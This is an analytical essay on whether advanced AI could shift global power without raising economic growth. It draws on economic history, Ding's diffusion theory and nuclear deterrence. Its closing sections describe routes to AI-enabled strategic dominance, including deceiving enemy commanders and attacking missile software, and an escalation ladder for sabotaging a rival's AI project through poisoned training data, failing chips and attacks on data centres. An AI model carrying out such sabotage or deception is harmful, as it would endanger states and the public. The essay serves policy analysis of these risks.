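# Can Advanced AI Decide Global Power Without Sustaining High Economic Growth?

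## What it means for AI to decide power, and to sustain growth

Advanced artificial intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. One debate is about whether it would decide which countries hold global power. Another is about whether it would make economies grow much faster than they do today and sustain that pace for decades.

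Some people give different answers to whether AI will decide power and whether it will sustain growth, even though a technology strong enough to reorder the world ought to make it much richer as well. The American economist Tyler Cowen, for example, expects AI to add little to growth but sees very high stakes between states. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he put the gain from AI at half a percentage point of growth a year, which he called "very much a guess". In *The AI arms race* (2026), also on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the biggest risk was the government with the most powerful AI becoming "the bad guy itself".

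Whether the two views are consistent depends on what "power" and "growth" mean. Power is a relation between actors, while growth is the rate at which a single economy expands, and it can be high or low regardless of how fast other economies grow.

### Power

The political scientist Robert Dahl started his 1957 paper *The Concept of Power* from the idea that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. A policeman who waves traffic into a side street has power over the drivers, but a bystander who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway. The actors can be people, offices or whole states.

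Dahl also measured power as the probability that B acts in a certain way if A does something, minus the probability that B acts that way if A does nothing. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a particular book over the holidays, which rises to 99% if the teacher threatens to fail him. The teacher's power over the student in this matter is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat didn't change the probability, the teacher's power would be zero.

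The words "in this one matter" are important. Dahl compares a professor who can bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with a police department that can stop about half of the students near his office from overstaying a parking limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say which has more power, because no common scale combines the number of people, the kind of act and the change in probability. States are hard to compare for the same reason. A country that can cut off a rival's supply of computer chips may still be unable to make that rival leave an island alone.

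Power also differs from the resources behind it, which Dahl called its bases. Three of them recur in arguments about AI:

- force, the capacity to destroy or to defend;
- output, which pays for force and also gives a country goods, loans and a market to offer or withhold;
- control of something that others depend on.

Advanced chips are the standard example of dependence. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), points out that no country could make them alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity, and that the United States would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. American export controls on AI chips exploit this kind of dependence. AI services could create a similar one. Cowen told the former White House officials Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul*,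 that the world will probably have two major AI networks, one American and one Chinese, and that other countries will have to choose between them.

Counting a country's resources is easier than measuring its power, and most comparisons of countries only count resources. Dahl rightly cautions that such a comparison is informative only as far as it supports an inference about how others will respond. By Davidson's figures, the American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, but it would be rash to infer that Washington can get Britain to do whatever Washington wants.

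The most extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought quotes his 2014 definition of this as a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In Dahl's terms, the holder would have a base of power large enough to get nearly any response from nearly everyone. AI could "decide power" in an ordinary sense with much less than this. It would do so if it were the main reason some states became able to get their way on important matters and others stopped being able to.

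### Growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces in a year, and economists adjust it for inflation to measure growth. It is a poor measure of shifts in power because national statisticians value defence, like most government services, at what it costs to provide. A weapon that upset a military balance would therefore add to GDP only what the government had spent on it.

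Growth can also be measured in output per person, which bears on living standards, or in total output, which bears more on a country's power relative to its rivals. China produces far less per person than the United States but is still its chief rival, partly because it has about four times as many people.

The usual benchmark for growth is the US record. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) plots US real GDP per person over about 150 years on a scale where steady growth makes a straight line, and a line of 2 percent a year fits closely. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor all arrived during this period. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because most industries end up using them, but none of them bent the line upward.

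Earlier general-purpose technologies may have contributed a lot even though growth stayed near 2 percent. Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that since the 1950s rising education has supplied about 0.5 percentage points of that growth, and a rising share of effort going into research another 0.7. Neither can rise forever. New general-purpose technologies every few decades may have kept growth steady, and AI may be the next one. If so, AI could matter a great deal to the economy while growth stayed at 2 percent, because growth would have fallen without it.

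"Sustained high growth" here means output per person growing well above 2 percent a year for decades. "Explosive growth" means growth of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. An economy growing at 30 percent doubles in a little over two and a half years.

Some economists take explosive growth seriously, on the demanding condition that AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that standard growth models consistently predict it under that condition, and rates it about as likely as not by the end of this century, given near-complete automation. Official analyses tend to leave this case out of their estimates. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Robin Hanson for the view that AI able to perform every human task would bring explosive growth, but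 excludes that case from its estimates, which concern specialised AI.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. They found that expert disagreement comes mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) instead says roughly that AI researchers anticipate AGI and economists, with a few exceptions, do not, but the survey is better evidence on why they disagree. Even in a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts surveyed forecast American GDP growth of around 4 percent a year. This does not refute the models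 that predict explosive growth, because surpassing people at "many" tasks is a weaker condition than surpassing them at "most or all".

### A higher level or a faster rate

A technology can raise an economy's output to a higher level, after which output grows at the old pace, or it can raise the pace of growth itself. *The fiscal mix and output*, from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, calls these a level effect and a growth effect. The two look alike at first because a level effect still produces some years of faster growth while the economy climbs to its new level. A textbook published by Macmillan gives the classic example of a country that starts saving more, grows rapidly for a time, and then slows.

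People often confuse a higher growth rate with a higher level of output. When the United States debated its 2017 tax law, supporters in the Senate cited an estimate that it might add 0.4 percentage points to the annual growth rate. The Tax Policy Center's *Comparing Estimates of the Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Policy* projected that output would be 0.3 percent higher in 2027. Although the figures look similar, the first implies a gain more than ten times as large, because the extra growth would accumulate each year and make output about 4 percent higher by 2027.

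For AI the difference is larger still. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the economics editor Timothy Taylor, reports an illustrative calculation by Jones that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. Spread over twenty years, that would add a little under 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its previous rate. A lasting rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent would produce a larger gain than this 19 percent after about eighteen years, and after fifty years the economy would be 63 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

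### How relative output moves

Relative output is one country's output divided by a rival's. If countries A and B start with equal output and grow at yearly rates *a* and *b*, the ratio after *t* years is ((1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*))^*t*. It depends on the gap between the two rates and hardly at all on how high they are. Here is what happens over twenty years to two economies that start at the same size.

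| Yearly growth | A's output, as a multiple of its start | B's output, as a multiple of its start | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2 percent | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Both 20 percent | 38.3 | 38.3 | 1.00 |
| A 4 percent, B 2 percent | 2.19 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| A 22 percent, B 20 percent | 53.4 | 38.3 | 1.39 |
| Both 2 percent, A also gains 19 percent once | 1.77 | 1.49 | 1.19 |

Two countries that both grow at 20 percent are transformed, but neither gains on the other. If A grows at 4 percent and B at 2, neither is growing explosively, yet A ends about 1.47 times as large as B. That is enough to catch up with a rival that grew at B's rate but started nearly 50 percent larger. If 4 percent already seems high, rates of 3 and 1 percent give a ratio of 1.48. In the last row of the table, a level effect in only one country changes the ratio permanently, even though both countries return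 to growing at 2 percent.

This arithmetic assumes fixed growth rates. Davidson's Forethought essay explores what happens if larger economies grow faster because of their size, in which case a small lead can widen without limit. The ratio of 1.47 also measures only one base of power, not how much compliance it would produce, from whom, or over what.

### Four positions

If power and growth can move separately, there are four combinations, and each has someone close to it.

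| | AI sustains high growth | AI does not sustain high growth |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides power** | Forethought, if the leader stops its technology spreading | Cowen, with a reservation |
| **AI does not decide power** | Forethought, if the technology spreads | Lawfare on power, Karger and colleagues' median forecast on growth |

Davidson appears twice because his conclusion is conditional. He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying it, and he does not know whether it would.

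Cowen belongs in the upper row only on the weaker sense of "decides", where AI helps to determine who gets their way on which questions. He does not expect a winner. In the interview with Sullivan and Finer, he predicted a stalemate between the United States and China, with its terms still open, including who controls Taiwan and the South China Sea.

The lower right cell needs two sources, one on power and one on growth. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that American superiority in AI is useful "on the margin" and objects to the picture of a race with a finish line. On growth, the median respondent in every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed expected about 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0 percent or less.

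### What would have to be true

The upper right cell is the puzzling one. For AI to decide power without sustaining high growth, four things would have to hold together.

1. Advanced AI gives some state a base of power that it would otherwise have lacked. This could be force, or control of something others need, or a gap in output of the size that moderate growth can open.
2. Rivals cannot copy or offset that advantage before it has changed what they do.
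3. Whatever holds output back does not hold back the base of power to the same degree.
4. Output stays held back for decades after the balance has shifted.

Much depends on the third condition. Cowen's obstacles to growth include slow regulators, workplaces that resist AI, energy shortages, and large government sectors that will not adopt AI quickly. A defence ministry is part of government and needs energy and factories too, so it is not obvious why AI should transform armies while barely affecting the rest of the economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) contains a possible reply. Faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the bottlenecks in production, whereas damaging just one can do great harm, and an AI superhuman at software could be used to attack a financial system. If so, AI may be able to do harm well before it can do much to raise production. That ability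 would be power in Dahl's sense only if somebody gives way because of it.

The fourth condition separates the claim from the weaker one that AI shifts power before it raises growth. If power shifts in one decade and output takes off in the next, AI has done both. Twenty or thirty years of growth near the old rate, in a country that had clearly gained power over its rivals through AI, would be evidence that AI can decide power without sustaining high growth. Growth far above 2 percent sustained over the same decades would count against this, as would a leader with much better AI whose rivals acted just as they would have without it.

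## Britain, the United States and the industrial revolutions

Britain became the world's leading power during the first industrial revolution, and the United States overtook it during the second. These are the standard examples of technology changing who holds power, and historians have estimated how fast both economies grew at the time.

### How fast Britain and America grew

Britain's economy grew slowly as it industrialized. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) estimates that output per person rose by 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, income takes about 145 years to double, compared with 35 years at the modern American rate of 2 percent. Total output grew faster, at 1.31 percent a year, because the population also grew. Even industry, which machines changed most, grew by only 3 percent a year between 1801 and 1851, and more than half of that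 growth came from additional workers.

| | Output, percent a year | Output per person, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1750s to 1800s | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Great Britain, 1800s to 1850s | 2.08 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom, 1870 to 1913 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| United States, 1870 to 1913 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

The British figures are from Broadberry, and the American ones are from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003), a standard compilation of historical output across countries. Growth of 3.9 percent would be high for a rich country now, but over half of it came from population growth. None of the per-person growth rates would be unusual today.

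Britain's growth stood out at the time because most other countries were hardly growing. On Maddison's figures, world output grew by about 0.9 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, while Britain's grew by about 2 percent. Broadberry adds that Britain got ahead more because its economy seldom shrank than because it grew quickly. Italy and Spain also had periods of growth, but tended to lose the gains in the bad years that followed.

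### Did Britain's share of the world economy rise eightfold?

Davidson writes in a Forethought essay that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 percent of world output to about 70 percent. Maddison's estimates give a smaller rise for Britain.

| Share of world GDP, percent | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
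|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 |
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 |

In Maddison's data, Britain's share of world GDP roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. The increase is eightfold only if measured from 1500, when the share was 1.1 percent, more than 250 years before James Watt's steam engine. Britain's share of world manufacturing comes closer to Davidson's claim. Paul Bairoch, in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982), put it at about 2 percent in 1750 and 20 percent in 1860.

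All such estimates are rough. Broadberry mentions newer research that puts Japan's output per person in 1874 about 34 percent above Maddison's figure. But an error of that size would not turn a threefold rise into an eightfold one.

The correction lowers the forecast for the United States. Davidson presumably multiplied the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, since multiplying America's 25 percent share by eight would give 200 percent. That ratio is about 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, or 73 percent of world output. Britain's ratio rose by a factor of about 3.3 between 1700 and 1870, and the same increase would take the United States to about 52 percent. Davidson's argument about runaway leads requires one country or bloc to have more than half of world output, which the United States would only just reach if it repeated Britain's rise.

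### Power did not move in step with output

Britain gained a great deal of power from this modest growth. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, it forced China to cede Hong Kong, pay an indemnity and open five ports to foreign trade. This is power in Dahl's sense, because the Chinese court would not otherwise have done any of it. Yet China's economic output was about six times Britain's in 1820 and still nearly twice Britain's in 1870.

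Steam played a part in the war. The iron steamer *Nemesis* could move up shallow rivers against the wind and tow sailing warships. But steam had hardly begun to affect the British economy. Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), estimated that it added about 0.02 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870.

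Steam was only one reason for the victory. Most of the British fleet was still under sail, and Britain also had better guns, an experienced navy and a tax system that could pay for both. But a few steamships were useful in war decades before steam engines raised national output much.

The United States overtook Britain in economic output decades before it matched Britain in naval strength. The two economies were about the same size in 1870, and by 1913 the American one was 2.3 times as large. In the mid-1890s the United States kept an army of fewer than 30,000 men, and Britain still had the strongest navy. Britain did not agree to limit its battle fleet to the size of the American one until it signed a treaty in 1922, after a world war that left it in debt to the United States. The United States could have built a large navy sooner but had mostly chosen not to.

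### Jeffrey Ding's explanation

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a theory of why these economic leads changed hands. He argues against an older view, which he calls the leading-sector theory, that a country gets ahead by being first to innovate in a few new, fast-growing industries. In this view, the country has to move early because its near-monopoly earns large export profits only until rivals catch up.

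Ding thinks that the larger gains come from general-purpose technologies, and that these gains come late. A machine that could be useful in most industries does little for national productivity until firms in those industries have redesigned their equipment, buildings and working methods around it, which takes decades. The country where the technology spreads most widely benefits most, even if another country invented it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, compares the older view to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

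Ding argues that the spread of a technology depends heavily on skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular factory or farm, not just a few brilliant inventors, and it needs links between those engineers and researchers at the frontier. He tests this on three cases.

**Britain, about 1780 to 1840.** Britain led in cotton, iron and steam, so the older theory also predicts its success. Ding argues that the timing and breadth of the gains fit his account better, because Britain pulled ahead as iron machinery spread through many industries, well after the great inventions. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install, repair and improve machines. Broadberry's survey gives this some support, citing the historian Joel Mokyr, who thought it important that British engineers could draw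 on a supply of skilled craftsmen that came partly from the apprenticeship system.

**The United States and Germany, about 1870 to 1914.** The United States pulled further ahead even though Germany dominated synthetic dyes and had stronger scientific institutions, which should have favoured Germany if monopolies in new industries were decisive. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools that cut metal parts to standard sizes, making the parts interchangeable. The method spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment, carried from one industry to the next by the many mechanical engineers trained at American colleges and technical institutes. Electricity, the most famous technology of the period, came too late to explain much of the lead before 1914.

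**Japan and the United States, about 1960 to 2000.** By the late 1980s Japanese firms sold about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy, but it never did. Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely through American industry, because American universities trained far more software engineers.

The Japanese case matters most to the argument because leading-sector theory made a clear prediction about Japan that turned out to be false.

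### Objections to Ding

If Broadberry is right, machine tools were not the main reason the United States overtook Britain. American industry already produced about 54 percent more per worker than British industry in 1870, and its lead was not much larger in 1990, at 63 percent. Across the whole economy, however, American output per worker went from 10 percent below Britain's to 33 percent above it. He attributes this change to services and the movement of workers off the land. Half of American workers were still in farming in 1870, compared with 22 percent in Britain, so America had many more people to move into better-paid work.

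Broadberry's table fits Ding's argument better over the shorter period that Ding studies. Between about 1870 and 1910, American output per worker relative to Britain's rose by 26 percent in industry and 25 percent in services. The overtaking happened during these decades, and the American lead in industry shrank back only later. But the movement of workers off farms was still a large part of the change, and a theory about engineers does not obviously explain it, though Ding could reply that machinery helped people leave.

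Broadberry also sees Japan's very fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s as recovery from its wartime economic collapse, after which growth settled down to the 1.5 to 2 percent a year that is usual in rich countries. If so, Japan would have slowed down however well it trained its software engineers.

Gregory Clark (2006), in *What made Britannia great?*, doubts that the industrial revolution explains Britain's rise at all. He attributes the rise mostly to population growth, which made Britain much larger relative to its neighbours. On Broadberry's figures, population accounts for nearly two thirds of the growth in British output between 1700 and 1870. Ding's theory is about productivity, so it does little to explain how a country gains power by having more people.

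With only three cases, it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Ding provides good evidence against the claim that a country must monopolise new industries to take the lead, but weaker evidence that engineering skills decide which country does.

### Slow diffusion and AI

Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he began studying the historical cases to see whether they held lessons for great-power competition in AI. He expects that competition to last decades and to depend on whether ordinary firms adopt the technology. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that Americans overrate China because they focus on its inventions and overlook its weakness at spreading them.

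China looks strong by the measures Ding distrusts. *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that China receives nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents and that 37 percent of top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, compared with 32 percent for American ones. It also describes a European Central Bank survey from late 2025 in which only 7 percent of firms said they used AI significantly. The barrier firms named most often was a lack of AI skills, as Ding would predict.

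The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but adoption is only as fast as changes in organisations, laws and habits, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it.

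Earlier technologies spread slowly. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about twenty more years to reach half. Factories had been laid out around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners put up new buildings and gave each machine its own motor.

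Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner, so they may well adopt AI faster than that average.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. However, they point out that this use covered only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The figures are now old, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

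They are also doubtful about a race between countries. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so they do not think governments can keep it from rivals for long. They think the talk of an arms race is about building models, and they found no matching rush to use AI carelessly.

### If power follows diffusion

Ding judges his cases by whether one great power sustains faster productivity growth than its rivals. By that measure, a country cannot gain power from a technology that does not raise its productivity, so AI should shift little power if it adds little to growth.

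If AI adds half a percentage point a year to American growth, as Cowen guesses, and nothing to China's, then after twenty years the American economy would be about 10 percent larger relative to China's than it would otherwise have been. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whom CFR quotes, expects less. He estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy uses its workers and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Even if one country got all of that gain and its rival none, their relative size would barely change. By comparison, between 1870 and 1913 the American economy grew to about 2.3 times its earlier size relative to Britain's.

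Small differences in growth add up if they last. An advantage of half a point a year would leave the leader about 60 percent larger relative to its rival after a century, but the rival would probably copy the technology long before then. Ding's theory therefore implies that AI would not cause a large shift in power if it raised growth only modestly, at least over the next few decades.

This argument is limited to power that comes from output. The Opium War is a counterexample to any broader version, since Britain forced its terms on China, which had a much larger economy.

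### What would make AI an exception

AI might do the work needed for its own adoption. In all of Ding's cases, the scarce resource was people who could fit a new technology into ordinary workplaces. Unlike a steam engine, an AI system that can do an engineer's job could write the software, plan the new workflow and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that law, liability and habit often limit adoption, and that engineers cannot remove these limits. If AI did get past them, it would raise growth as well as shift power, and the two expectations would no longer conflict.

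A country could also gain power by controlling something that others need. CFR expects some countries to gain little from AI overall but still have leverage because they dominate a key input. Ding's theory leaves this out, although one of his cases contains an example. Britain bought most of its dyes from Germany before 1914, and the war left it short of dye even for army uniforms. The shortage was inconvenient but not decisive, and Britain and the United States soon built their own dye industries. Advanced chips are much harder to copy than dyes, so this kind of leverage could last longer with AI.

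The most important possible exception is military. An army or an intelligence agency could use AI to great effect without waiting for thousands of small firms to adopt it. Ding and Allan Dafoe argue against expecting this in *Engines of Power* (2021). They studied electricity and concluded that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but late, and mostly help countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. Electricity mattered in the Second World War partly because making aluminium for aircraft took huge amounts of power. AI would follow the same path if its main military use were to make factories, logistics and planning somewhat better.

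Ding and Dafoe contrast general-purpose technologies with narrower ones, such as nuclear weapons, that affect war directly. AI could be both. A few hundred people could effectively use a system for finding flaws in an enemy's computer networks, whatever was happening in the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret, so their case for slow effects does not cover the use most likely to have fast ones.

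## Nuclear weapons and the distribution of power

The nuclear bomb is the clearest example of a technology that mattered greatly for power and little for growth. If AI decided power without making economies grow much faster, it might do so in the same way. It therefore helps to know how much power the bomb gave the states that had it.

### What the bomb cost and what it added to growth

The United States spent $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946 on the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb. This was about fifteen times the first estimate, but a small part of the economy. A study for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), put the cost in the most expensive year at 0.4 percent of GDP. The average over the five years was nearer 0.2 percent.

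The American monopoly lasted four years, from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and some of them, such as Pakistan and North Korea, are poor.

Nuclear power came later and remained a small part of the world's energy supply. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) compares AI with the early nuclear age, counts about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working reactors worldwide. On his figures, nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022. Nuclear power supplied just under 4 percent of the world's primary energy in 2024, about the same as in 1983.

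By a rough calculation, nuclear power could have added little to economic growth. Energy usually costs the world less than a tenth of its output, so the 4 percent of energy that nuclear plants supply is worth less than 0.4 percent of output. If the plants had never existed and the energy to replace them had cost twice as much, world output would be lower by about that amount. This is a one-time difference in the level of output, spread over seventy years.

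The bomb may also have helped growth by making a third world war less likely. Nobody can measure this effect well, and any benefit went to countries with and without the weapon.

### How much the bomb decided

Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic attack, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war that week contributed. The American nuclear monopoly achieved less after that. It did not stop the Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for almost a year. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and Ferguson also stresses its restraint in those years.

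In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. They examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behavior or face military force. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. This held after Sechser and Fuhrmann accounted for the possibility that nuclear states choose different kinds of disputes.

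Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to getting most of what states want from each other. A state cannot use a nuclear bomb to seize a province without ruining the province, and using one to settle an ordinary dispute would harm the attacker so much that the target can reasonably assume the threat is a bluff. Henry Kissinger similarly argued in 1957 that the threat of all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be believed.

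Some scholars disagree. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) looked at a smaller set of crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more weapons won more often. A count of explicit threats can also miss cases where a weaker state gives way before anyone threatens it, which would still be power in Dahl's terms.

The 2026 US attack on Iran suggests that military superiority of any kind has limits. According to Ferguson, the United States killed Iran's supreme leader and destroyed much of its armed forces. The remaining regime then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats and a few drone strikes, and in June the United States still could not reopen it by force without unacceptable consequences, despite having nuclear weapons and some of the best military AI. The Pentagon said it hit more than 2,000 targets in four days, and AI helped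 find them, though Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated its role.

The usual reply is that nuclear weapons mainly prevent conquest. Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that neither side can win a war if each can destroy the other regardless of what happens on the battlefield. Sechser and Fuhrmann largely agree, since they think nuclear weapons are useful for defence and doubt only their value for coercion. States have attacked nuclear powers, as Argentina did by invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, but none has conquered one.

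The protection of nuclear weapons depends little on wealth, as North Korea shows. Its economy is less than a fiftieth the size of South Korea's, yet invading it would now risk the loss of several cities. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody conquered North Korea in the fifty years before it had the bomb either. Deterrence is generally hard to prove because no one can observe the wars it prevented.

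### Secure second strike

A nuclear state is safe from conquest only if its weapons would survive an attack. A first strike tries to destroy a rival's weapons before the rival can launch them, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by putting missiles in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos, so that no single kind of attack can destroy them all. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit nuclear deterrence with a central role in preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

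If a state has *N* warheads, a first strike destroys a share *d* of them, and the attacker's missile defences stop a share *i* of the rest, then on average *N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *i*) warheads will reach their targets. The table below uses 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025, and assumes that each one survives or fails independently.

| Destroyed by the first strike | Survivors intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
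|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 50 percent | 15 | almost 100 percent |
| 99 percent | 50 percent | 3 | 95 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 0.6 | 45 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 0.06 | 6 percent |

Real warheads do not fail independently, because one submarine that the attacker misses can carry dozens. Even so, the attacker has to be almost perfect at both tasks and cannot test either against a real enemy in advance.

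The formula does not depend on GDP. Once a state can afford a few hundred warheads that are hard to find, it has a minimum level of security that a richer rival cannot remove by spending more. A country whose economy grew to ten times the size of China's would still face China's 600 warheads. An AI lead could therefore give one nuclear power control over another only if it provided a way around this protection.

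Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival but little else. A country that leads in AI could still take markets and allies from a nuclear-armed rival and win disputes with it over third countries. Most states have no nuclear weapons. Some of these rely on a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them, and the rest have no nuclear protection.

### Could AI get round a nuclear deterrent?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two ways that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could change the balance of power. It could bring "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. Or it could bring a "strategic monopoly", in which nuclear deterrence itself fails.

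They suggest several ways AI might create such a monopoly. It might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or find every mobile missile launcher. It might also design a missile defence that works, or deceive an enemy's commanders about what is happening. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, have forecast military advantages of this kind.

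Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts these routes would work, because countermeasures could defeat them and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They add that AI might make nuclear forces easier to protect in some respects. But they do not accept that a threat is unlikely just because it is hard to imagine. People could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

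Neither side has evidence from an actual superintelligence, but some routes to disarming a rival are clearly more demanding than others. Watching a whole ocean or intercepting hundreds of missiles would require building huge numbers of sensors and interceptors. Sceptics, Fearon among them, point out that brilliant designs still have to pass through procurement and production. If production limits keep AI from raising growth, they would also slow these routes. An attack on the software that controls the missiles would need far less manufacturing, so it is a more plausible way for AI to decide power while growth stays low. However, the defender can isolate, duplicate and simplify those systems, and the attacker would not know until it struck whether it had found all of them.

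Fear of such a breakthrough could change what states do even if the breakthrough never came. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI makes states more likely to attack to stop a rival from getting ahead. The Cold War balance took years of diplomacy and contact between the two militaries to settle, whereas a lead in AI might change within weeks or months.

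Ferguson thinks China might already have reason to act early, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and with it TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might not need to invade. He suggests it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to resist.

Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power to stop it from building superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack is hard to imagine if the technology looks harmless. Yet in the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the odds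 of escalation had been "1 in 3 to even".

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its rivals to disable a threatening project has little reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this position.

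They describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying on a rival's AI developers, then covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. It then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the buildings, and finally wider hostilities. They doubt physical attacks would be necessary. They also argue that defence is impractical, because no one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long.

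To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, put large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks a centre that only serves ordinary customers. The resulting standoff would delay superintelligence while states work out how to verify each other's promises.

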